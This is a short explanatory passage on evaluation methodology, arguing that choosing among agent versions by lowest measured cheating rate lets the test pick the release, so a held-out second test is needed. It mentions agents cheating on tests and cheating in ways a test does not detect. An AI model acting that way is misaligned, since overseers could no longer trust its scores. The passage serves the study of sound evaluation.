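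Keeping test tasks out of the training data is not enough to make a score hard to game. If a developer trains twenty versions of a team of agents and releases the one with the lowest measured cheating rate, the test has determined which version is released, even though no agent trained on it. That version may have the lowest rate because it cheats less or because it cheats in ways the test doesn't detect. To find out which, the developer needs a second test that wasn't used to choose the version.
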